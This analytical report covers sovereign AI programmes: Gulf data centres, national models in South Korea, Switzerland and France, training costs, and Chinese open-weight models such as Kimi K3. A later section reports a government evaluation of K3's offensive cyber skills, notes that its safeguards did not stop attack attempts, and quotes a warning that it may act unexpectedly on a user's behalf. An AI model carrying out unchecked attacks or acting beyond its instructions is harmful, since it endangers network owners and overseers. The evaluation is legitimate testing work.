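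Both countries chose data centres because they have an advantage in energy. In the Emirates, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer may wait years for a grid connection. The advantage is limited, because the full campus would add a quarter to the roughly 173 terawatt-hours of electricity the country used in 2025. Emirati companies are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply 1 GW around the clock, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres.

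A looser norm on supplying chips explains much of the scale and timing of imports since 2025. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in the same week that Trump announced the Gulf deals. A fully built five-gigawatt campus could hold around two million newer chips, about forty times the number of H100s that the rule allotted to a country by default. The Gulf states already wanted the chips, but they needed US permission to import them on this scale.

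Falling assurance has had much less visible effect. The ambassador said in May 2026 that "we are not hedging", and the government does not appear to have changed course after the June withdrawal. If fear of an American cutoff were driving the programme, the withdrawal should have pushed the Emirates towards other suppliers or a more independent national system. Arab governments could buy armed drones from China when the United States refused to sell them, but G42 has no equally good substitute for Nvidia's chips. By September it was considering selling control of itself to Americans to keep the chips.

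## South Korea, Switzerland and France: building national models

The Gulf programmes have put most of their money into data centres, which mainly foreign companies will use. South Korea, Switzerland and France have each produced a large model from scratch, starting with random weights instead of adapting someone else's model. None of these models reached the frontier, but each cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. The cost of matching a given model also keeps falling, while the cost of building a frontier model rises.

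### What a training run costs

Published training costs for a model usually cover only the final training run. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated this cost for 45 models for the research institute Epoch AI. They added the cost of electricity to the hardware's depreciation during each run. Their estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average.

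Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues also counted experiments and staff in the cost of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two older models. Hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of that cost, staff (including their company shares) 29 to 49 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. Their full paper (2024) puts server components at 15 to 22 per cent and the links between machines at 9 to 13 per cent.

Europe's high electricity prices add little to the cost of a model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, but on these shares a doubled price would add only 2 to 6 per cent to the total. Getting enough power to one place is harder. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which they call the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, needs 130 to 180 megawatts and costs three to five billion dollars.

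The final training run is also a small part of a developer's computing bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with 9.6 per cent going to final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

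Denain and Wu expected followers to spend relatively less on experiments, since the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it. Still, a government that budgets only for the final training run will probably need four to ten times that amount, not counting salaries.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 operations. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites an Epoch figure of $480 million for the run's hardware and electricity. The closed frontier models of 2026 have no public compute estimates, so any cost given for them is a projection.

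Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives a higher, more recent rate of 3.5. It also reports that training compute is growing by a factor of five a year and chip performance per dollar by 49 per cent a year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year, which is consistent with the reported rate.

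The cost of matching a fixed level of performance moves the other way, because better algorithms halve the compute it needs about every eight months. If a run costs C today and frontier costs grow g times a year, then after t years:

Cost of a frontier run = C × g^t

Cost of matching today's model = C × (1/2)^(12t/8)

The second formula counts only better algorithms. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further, as the last row shows.

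| A run that costs $100 million today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier run, growing 2.4 times a year | $240 million | $576 million | $1.38 billion |
| New frontier run, growing 3.5 times a year | $350 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Matching the original model, better algorithms only | $35 million | $12.5 million | $4.4 million |
| Matching it with cheaper chips too | $24 million | $5.6 million | $1.3 million |

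At the slower growth rate, matching a year-old frontier model costs about a tenth as much as a current frontier training run, and matching a two-year-old model costs about a hundredth as much. These figures are averages over many models. A newcomer gets the savings only if its engineers know the newer methods, and its staff costs don't fall in the same way.

A follower can also learn from the leaders' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up, and considers three ways it might try. One is to invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay researchers more. Another is to copy published or rumoured methods. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But leaders can copy too, especially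 from open models.

Distillation from the leaders' models helps the follower most. According to a weak guess in the article, it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. Smaller models gain less. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent after training on R1's answers, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent.

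### South Korea's competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build a national foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The teams came from the internet company Naver, SK Telecom, the games company NC, LG's AI research arm and the start-up Upstage. The government pledged about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) and set a target of at least 95 per cent of leading foreign models' performance. It planned to review the teams every six months and eliminate some until two remained.

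SK Telecom's A.X K1 is useful for estimating costs because its developers disclosed a lot. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security, lists it at 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are used for any given piece of text. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) over about 73 days. It used Nvidia H200 chips that SK Telecom obtained itself, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536.

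That comes to between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, the run would have cost about $3 million to $8 million. If the final run took the same share of computing as at the three companies they studied, computing for the whole project would have cost roughly $12 million to $84 million.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. The Korean model A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2 × 10^24 operations. Grok 4 used about 250 times as many. A.X K1's training run was closer in size to that of DeepSeek's V3 a year earlier.

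SK Telecom reported that A.X K1 scored 89.8 per cent on AIME 2025, about five points below GPT-5. The gap is bigger on broader tests. In January 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave LG's entry, K-EXAONE, 32 points on its general index, when the leading American models had about 50. That was a strong result for an open-weight model, but at about two-thirds of the best score, it was well short of the ministry's target on this measure.

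The most heated arguments in the competition were about what counts as building from scratch. On New Year's Day 2026 the head of another Korean AI company claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by Z.ai, because some of the weights looked alike. Upstage invited experts to inspect its training records, which showed that training had started from random weights, and the accuser apologised. Naver's model did use another company's weights, from Alibaba's Qwen, in the component that handled images, and Naver said this was normal engineering practice.

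In January the ministry dropped Naver because of the foreign component and NC because of its low scores. It later gave one of the vacant places to the start-up Motif Technologies.

The rule against foreign weights makes sense if the aim is to train Korean engineers, since a team that borrows a component doesn't learn to build it. It does much less for security of supply, because Alibaba cannot recall weights that Naver already has. The rules allowed Nvidia chips, which Washington can withhold, and all the leading teams used them. SK Telecom's consortium trained A.X K1 on Nvidia chips even though its members include Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips.

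The competition began ten months before the American directive of June 2026, so the directive did not cause it, but doubt about foreign suppliers was already one of the motives. The technical report for A.X K1, as quoted by CNAS, gives the aim of reducing "reliance on foreign proprietary models". The government also wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, for industrial reasons and for prestige.

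### Switzerland's public model

Public institutions built Switzerland's Apertus models. The country's two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and its national supercomputing centre started the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023. In September 2025 they released Apertus models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the training data and code as well as the weights, which few developers do. They trained the models on about 15 trillion tokens from more than a thousand languages and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training.

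The developers estimate that a team with everything already working could train the larger model in about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $13 million to $27 million at the rental prices used above. The run took about 6 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as A.X K1, because the model uses all 70 billion parameters for every token. Grok 4 still took about eighty times as many operations as this run.

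The project looked cheaper than that to the people running it. They had about 20 million francs of dedicated funding for 2025 to 2028 and the use of Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 such chips that Switzerland had bought for general scientific use. A country without such a machine would have to buy or rent one. Switzerland was also in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited its future chip imports if BIS had enforced it.

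The developers of Apertus reported that its 70-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5 per cent on general language-understanding tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, released fourteen months earlier, scored 67.3 per cent, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a year older than Apertus, scored 69.8 per cent. Apertus was therefore about a year behind open-weight models of its size, and further behind the closed frontier. It was also weaker at mathematics and programming than these averages suggest.

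Apertus has still been useful. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino trained Apertus further to translate confidential documents, and that the resulting model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton could also have adapted a foreign open-weight model for this, but with Apertus, officials and researchers can check what went into the model, and Swiss universities now have people who have trained a large model.

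### Mistral

France's best-known models come from a private company, Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch company ASML. The total is more than four times what South Korea's government pledged to all five of its teams. The French state supports Mistral mainly by buying from it and promoting it. The armed forces ministry, for example, announced a framework agreement with the company in January 2026.

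Mistral released Large 3 as an open-weight model in December 2025 and says it trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active at a time, and its design closely resembles DeepSeek V3's. Mistral did not disclose how much text it trained the model on, so the calculation for A.X K1 can't be repeated for Large 3.

At its release, Mistral's Large 3 ranked second among open models without a reasoning mode on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. But by then the strongest models reasoned step by step. OpenAI had introduced the technique fifteen months earlier, and Mistral offered it only in a series of smaller models. Large 4 followed in October 2026.

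| | A.X K1 | Apertus 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and release | South Korea, December 2025 | Switzerland, September 2025 | France, December 2025 |
| Who paid | SK Telecom, with state grants | The state | Private investors |
| Parameters | 519 billion (33 billion active) | 70 billion | 675 billion (41 billion active) |
| Chips | 1,024 to 1,536 | Up to 4,096 | 3,000 |
| Operations in main run (calculated) | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | Undisclosed |

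Mistral has since moved into data centres. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer chips. The cluster is large, but at 40 per cent of its maximum speed it would need well over a year to perform as many operations as were used to train Grok 4, even if Mistral used it only for training.

Of the three countries, France least supports the claim that weaker norms spread frontier AI. Investors funded Mistral because they expected a return, and it was training models before any of the norms in question had visibly weakened. Since then, fear of being cut off from American technology may well have helped it find customers.

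### How many others are building

CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects includes all three programmes. Its methods memo, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), limits it to government-backed projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's compilers on consensusdrift, reports that the first edition, in April 2026, tracked 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. An August update, with data to June, lists 184 projects in 67 countries.

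Investment is far more concentrated than projects. Two in five of the countries have a single project. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, disclosed totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. CNAS warns that these figures mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so the real distribution could differ.

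Most governments are also buying buildings and chips instead of training models. Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of all projects and 80 per cent of those announced in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. According to the index, the United States and China still have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues put the shares at roughly 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, with 5 per cent for the European Union.

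The share of projects with a foreign partner fell between the two editions, from about 70 per cent to 63 per cent. Most of those partners are still American. About half of the new projects since January have no disclosed foreign partner. This could mean that governments are becoming more self-reliant, but a government can leave a partner unnamed, and a government that buys Nvidia chips through a local dealer still depends on Nvidia.

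More states are also training models from scratch. CNAS counts 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. It attributes the rise to a fear of being cut off, but doesn't say how it established that motive. All the models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Of 25 projects that adapt a named foreign model, 14 use Meta's Llama.

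The count stops in the month of the American directive, so it can't show how governments reacted, but the trend was already under way. There were 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, so the pace was high but not accelerating.

### Owning a model that trails the frontier

Analysts draw different conclusions from these costs. Woodward and Rogoyski think that states with little existing capability should not try to train frontier models, because doing so takes billions of dollars, compounding each year, gigawatts of power and researchers they can't hire. They recommend that these states instead control inference and maintain a team to test models, which they estimate would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in total. This capability, which they call "a floor, not parity", would still let a state do much of its cyber defence, including sorting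 alerts and deciding which software to patch first.

The Korean and Swiss runs suggest that the line is in about the right place, but that states below it have more options than "frontier or nothing" implies. Many middle-income states could afford a main training run costing under $30 million. A state can download a better model for free, but building its own gives it trained people, control over the data and a team that can make the next version if foreign developers stop publishing theirs.

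To keep pace with the frontier, a state has to keep raising its spending after it builds its first model. If it spends the same amount every year, better algorithms and cheaper chips let it do about 4.2 times as much with that money each year. Frontier developers get the same gain and also spend 2.4 times as much each year, so they can do about ten times as much. The state's lag therefore grows by roughly four and a half months a year. To hold the lag steady, the state would have to multiply its spending by 2.4 each year, or by 3.5 if frontier spending keeps growing at its recent rate.

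Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar argument about national champions in *Import Imperatives*. He expects companies at the very frontier to take most of the revenue, leaving followers with rising costs and not enough income to cover them. He worries more about politics. A government that has put a few hundred million into a local champion won't want to admit failure, and may push its own offices and businesses to use worse tools. He illustrates this with French civil servants who struggle with a state-approved video service before giving up and using the telephone.

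In that essay, Leicht proposes instead importing the best models under agreements between governments and developers. He identifies three risks for importers. A supplier may raise its prices, which competition can limit. It may ration a scarce service, which widely distributed data centres can make less severe. It may also cut the customer off, and for that he suggests secure domestic facilities and a European developer, such as Mistral, jointly sustained as a fallback.

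Importing is easily the cheapest way to get frontier performance, since the buyer pays only for use and not for development. But it exposes the buyer to the third danger, which occurred in June. Keeping Mistral within a year of the frontier as a shared fallback would cost more than Leicht's brief mention suggests. By the estimates above, it would cost a tenth as much as a frontier run every year, plus the experiments behind it, and the total would rise as the frontier advances.

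### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries other than the United States and China could reach the frontier by pooling chips, researchers and data. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share one run. The group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, which includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

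They reject the cheaper options. A state that buys closed models can lose access to them. Open models' licences may forbid military use, as Meta's does, and security agencies may stop the release of open models once the models become dangerous enough. National champions duplicate one another's spending.

Their projection puts the cost of the leading training run at $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster at $20.6 billion in 2028. The European Union's commitments of more than €20 billion would roughly pay for one such cluster. But the projection uses the older growth rate of 2.4 times a year. At 3.5 times, the 2028 run would cost about $20 billion. If final runs stay near a tenth of research computing, even a $6.6 billion run implies about $66 billion of research computing. The memo does not estimate that cost, although it says that staying competitive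 will probably need significantly more investment.

The hardware looks somewhat more promising. Five planned European "gigafactories" would each have about 100,000 advanced chips by 2027. Together, they might equal a little over a million H100s if they used current chips. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The European chips would also be split across five sites and, as the memo notes, most would be American.

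According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has spent a decade in California. It measures how many people a joint project could try to recruit, but is weak evidence of how many would come.

After the June directive, Leicht (2026) argued in *The Moonshot* for a joint project on a much larger scale. He still prefers access deals and mutual dependence with the United States. But if frontier systems turn out to be decisive and Washington stays unreliable, he argues, states will need their own systems, and only an effort that copies what already works will be enough. He proposes that the European Union, Canada and Australia start the project and commit most of the money and chips in advance so that members can't easily leave. He doubts that Britain, Japan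 or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend on American protection.

He expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the plan is impossible. Reed, writing up an interview with him, reports that he estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, about half a per cent of the three founders' combined annual output.

It is also much closer than the Oxford figures to what the leading companies spend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. If OpenAI's budget tripled again in 2027, it would reach $150 billion. Leicht's coalition would then be matching one American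 company for a year or two, and only if it could start at once, but gigawatt data centres take about two years to build.

Dependence on the United States or slow delivery may be a bigger obstacle than money. South Korea's plutonium plant and Malaysia's plan to use Huawei chips both ended because each country needed something else from Washington. A coalition would be harder to pressure than a single state, but it would still need to buy American-designed chips, even though its aim would be to depend less on the United States. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, took seventeen years from proposal to first services, and a frontier model that arrived even two years late would only match models that were already cheap.

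### How much the frontier is worth

The frontier premium, or how much better the best models are than the free ones, determines whether any of these sums is worth paying. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil combine it with the speed of progress to get four possible worlds, which they call Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, because developers have learned to prevent distillation and the United States has kept its lead in chips.

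They don't say which world is most likely, and they note that the two variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute can both speed up progress and widen the lead. They advise preferring measures that help in several worlds, so they favour supply-chain leverage. South Korea's memory chips probably give it more influence than the A.X K1 model does.

If the gap stays small, a national model is cheap but offers little beyond what anyone can already download, and a government would do better to spend the money on putting AI to use. If the gap becomes large, a programme the size of South Korea's or Switzerland's can't close it, and a government must either bargain for access or spend on Leicht's scale. A modest national model is most valuable in the narrower case where a state loses access to American models and good open-weight models also become scarce.

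## Chinese open-weight models as a source of supply

Good open-weight models are currently easy to get, and the best of them come from China. A government that downloads one gets a trained model without paying to train it. It still has to pay for inference, and it doesn't get the training data or the experience of building the model.

Nobody can recall published model weights, because every copy works without contacting the developer. If Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, deleted its best open model tomorrow, copies in other countries would still work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the abilities a developer permanently gives up by publishing weights: detecting misuse, improving safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing the model.

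### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as South Korea's A.X K1. Most of them belong to 896 "experts", which are smaller networks inside the model, and only 16 experts run for each token. Processing a token therefore uses only 104 billion parameters, under 4 per cent of the total. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts.

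K3 came close to the best closed models when it was released. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 ranked second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Moonshot AI acknowledges in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot's comparison may slightly favour K3, because Fable 5 used a fallback on 35 per cent of the tasks in one programming test, which Moonshot says may have lowered Fable 5's score.

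Moonshot AI's licence for K3 suits governments well because it lets anyone copy, modify and run the model for free, and exempts internal use from its commercial conditions. A ministry could therefore run K3 for its own staff without asking Moonshot. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year, so a large national telephone company would have to negotiate with Moonshot before selling access to local businesses.

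Officials can't examine K3 as thoroughly as they can Switzerland's Apertus. NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on its website, lists the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, which is a reason to restrict what the model can do on a government network.

### The chips needed to run it

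Most of K3's weights take up four bits each, and a byte is eight bits. A first estimate of the memory needed is:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB)

The actual file is about 1.56 TB. Details in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explain most of the difference. The format stores weights in groups of 32, and each group needs an extra 8-bit number to set its scale. That raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 TB. Moonshot also left some parts of the model uncompressed, including those that process images.

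The chips must hold all of this in their own fast memory, with room to spare for the conversations in progress.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the file | Published set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 32 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |

The published set-ups are larger partly because manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory in total, which leaves about 743 GB free. Eight B200s fall 25 GB short, according to Spheron, a cloud company that also suggests the H100 set-up. The H200 figure comes from an NVIDIA deployment guide.

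One server is enough to run K3 but not to serve many people. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a free program for running models, says K3 "can barely fit" on a single B300 server. On 16 slightly different chips, the developers generated 118 tokens a second for one user, or 370 with a small helper model that guesses the next words for K3 to check. Both speeds are far faster than anyone reads. To serve many users, the developers recommend several servers, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

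### What it costs, and who could pay

The American supplier Exxact lists a server with eight B300s for $413,237 before shipping and tax, though the price is undated. The server draws about 15.5 kilowatts, so a year's electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $14,000, not counting cooling. DataPacket rents out a similar machine from $40,228 a month, according to its listing *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)*. At that price, a government would spend more on eleven months' rent than on buying the server.

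Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 chips fits in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from an investment newsletter, puts the rack's price at just under $5 million, based on recent purchase orders. Installing the rack in an existing data centre brings the total to about $5.7 million.

| Set-up | Up-front cost | Yearly running cost | States that could pay |
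|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-chip server | $0.4 million | About $14,000 for electricity | Almost all |
| One 72-chip rack | $5.7 million | $240,000 to $410,000 | Most middle-income states |
| Ten racks | $57 million | $2.4 million to $4.1 million | Middle powers and larger middle-income states |

These costs exclude engineers, security and the data-centre building. A low-income state could afford a server for a small group of specialists, such as its cyber defence team. Kenya or Peru could probably pay for a rack. Ten racks would cost less than a sixth of what South Korea's government pledged to its model competition. They would fall within the range Woodward and Rogoyski give for serving a whole government and its critical infrastructure.

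Running K3 domestically can still cost more than paying Moonshot to run it. A rack costs roughly $1.45 million a year over five years, including the purchase. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so the same money would buy about 97 billion tokens a year. To match that, the rack would have to average about 3,100 tokens a second around the clock, enough to serve 26 people continuously at 118 tokens a second each. Moonshot also charges for input, which lowers the break-even point somewhat. A small ministry that uses the model only during office hours might not reach it, and would in effect be paying extra to ensure that nobody could switch the model off.

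Some states could afford the machines but would have trouble buying them. Under the November 2026 rule, a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil generally needs an American licence for even one such server. K3 also runs on AMD chips, but AMD is American too. vLLM's *Kimi K3* links to a version converted for Huawei's Ascend chips, which a state under an American embargo could use if Huawei has chips to sell.

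### The British and American test of K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well K3 could attack computers, so it is useful evidence of what a state gets when it downloads the model. UK AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing models, published it on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for intermediate steps such as making the program crash. K3 scored 32 per cent. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent. But K3 never reached the last step, running its own code on the target. The leading closed models reached that step for 20 of the 41 flaws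 on average.

The second test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above K3 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
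| Full attacks completed, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The number of completed attacks is the weakest of these measures. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average step reached uses every attempt, so it is better evidence that K3 trails. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the test did not penalise K3 for actions that would have set off alarms. The institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

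They ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone. A second evaluator, Irregular, found much the same pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, but that K3's research into new vulnerabilities never led to a confirmed security impact.

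The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but foreign customers get the public versions, which have the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A state that wants an AI system to probe networks, whether to defend its own or to attack others, may therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger American model that refuses the work.

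### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by comparing a new open model's release date with that of an earlier closed model that performed equally well, and the result depends on the tasks they use. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so AISI puts the lag at four months.

| Estimate | Published | Basis | Lag |
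|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Forecast of the general gap | Up to 9 months |

AISI trusts its longer estimate less because it comes from a smaller set of tests. A model can also stall in a simulated attack because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step. Still, the range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

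These lags measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones, so they don't show how soon an open model will match today's closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its four-month figure does not predict how quickly open models will repeat those jumps. K3's results in July suggest that open models had not yet done so.

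The nine-month figure is less certain than the others. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and predicts that the gap will grow if stronger defences against distillation hold Chinese laboratories back. It doesn't explain how it gets to nine. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, but the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' general index, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that difference comes from a recent change to the index that counted against Chinese models.

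Chip controls could widen the gap by slowing the training of new Chinese models. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but Huawei's next chip will do about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's newest. Because training and testing take months, most of the effect of the November rule should appear in models released in 2027. The tighter rules have also left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report that the article cites. Governments in the region might be able to rent that capacity cheaply to run models that are already public.

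American companies can also hold back their competitors by limiting distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on the answers of another. Distillation works better when the laboratory can also see the reasoning behind those answers, so the leading companies now hide much of it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having to deal with such measures.

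The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block most requests for working attacks, so a student model would have few good examples to copy. Distillation would also explain how K3 could be close to Fable at office work but far behind at exploiting software. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation K3 involved, and a shortage of computing power for practising long tasks might have the same effect.

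### How secure the supply is

A government with a copy of K3 can keep using it, but it depends on Moonshot to release the next version. Commercial motives are the most likely cause of an interruption in supply. Alibaba, whose Qwen models many others have built on, offers the larger Qwen 4 only as a closed service. Moonshot priced K3 at the level of leading closed models, and a company that can charge that much has less reason to give away its best models. Still, Moonshot has published several generations of models, and free weights help an unfamiliar company find users abroad.

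The Chinese government could also restrict the publication of model weights. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need permission for export, just as the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok. The government could add model weights to the list if it decided that open release was helping its rivals or making dangerous capabilities too widely available. So far it has gained influence from the spread of Chinese models, which probably makes a general ban less attractive.

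In the United States, by contrast, there is pressure to keep Chinese models out. After K3's announcement, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked Washington to do more to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the country, according to Semafor. Both companies sell competing models, but the test results give their argument some support, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill in January 2025 to ban all imports of Chinese AI technology, but it has not become law.

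Letters published in July 2026 opposed restrictions on open-weight models. Much of the case for openness is unrelated to China. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, says that open models let users keep their data private and adapt a model to their needs, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Hugging Face also relied partly on open models to investigate the attack on its servers.

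The two sides are partly arguing about different problems. A ban on American companies using K3 might reduce the risk of hidden flaws in American software and would deny Moonshot some customers. It would not stop a criminal abroad who already has the model's weights. Keeping the weights from criminals would require limiting their publication, which only Moonshot or the Chinese government could do.

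An American ban would not bind a ministry in Nairobi, but it could still make K3 harder to use there. Its main download page is on Hugging Face, an American site, and much of the software and hardware for running it comes from American companies. Washington could also make chip supplies conditional on not using Chinese models, much as it persuaded the Emirates to cut AI ties with China. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, as an alternative for dependent states, open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. They advise states to keep copies, which are easy to make now, while the model file and the software are legal and free. ModelScope, a Chinese site, already hosts a version of K3.

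Western developers could replace some of the supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Inkling 2 Mini, a new American open model, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's widely used Qwen 3.8-27B. Both are small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer, and they score less than half as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A state that lost access to new Chinese releases could still find a good model for translating or summarising documents, but would struggle to find an open model close to the frontier.

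### Which governments use Chinese models

Singapore is the clearest case of a government programme building on a Chinese model. In November 2025 AI Singapore, the national AI programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model, Sea-Lion, based on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions used American open models from Meta and Google. The choice came seven months before Fable was withdrawn, and Qwen's training in many Asian languages is enough to explain it. MBZUAI, in the Emirates, also built K2 Think from a Qwen model.

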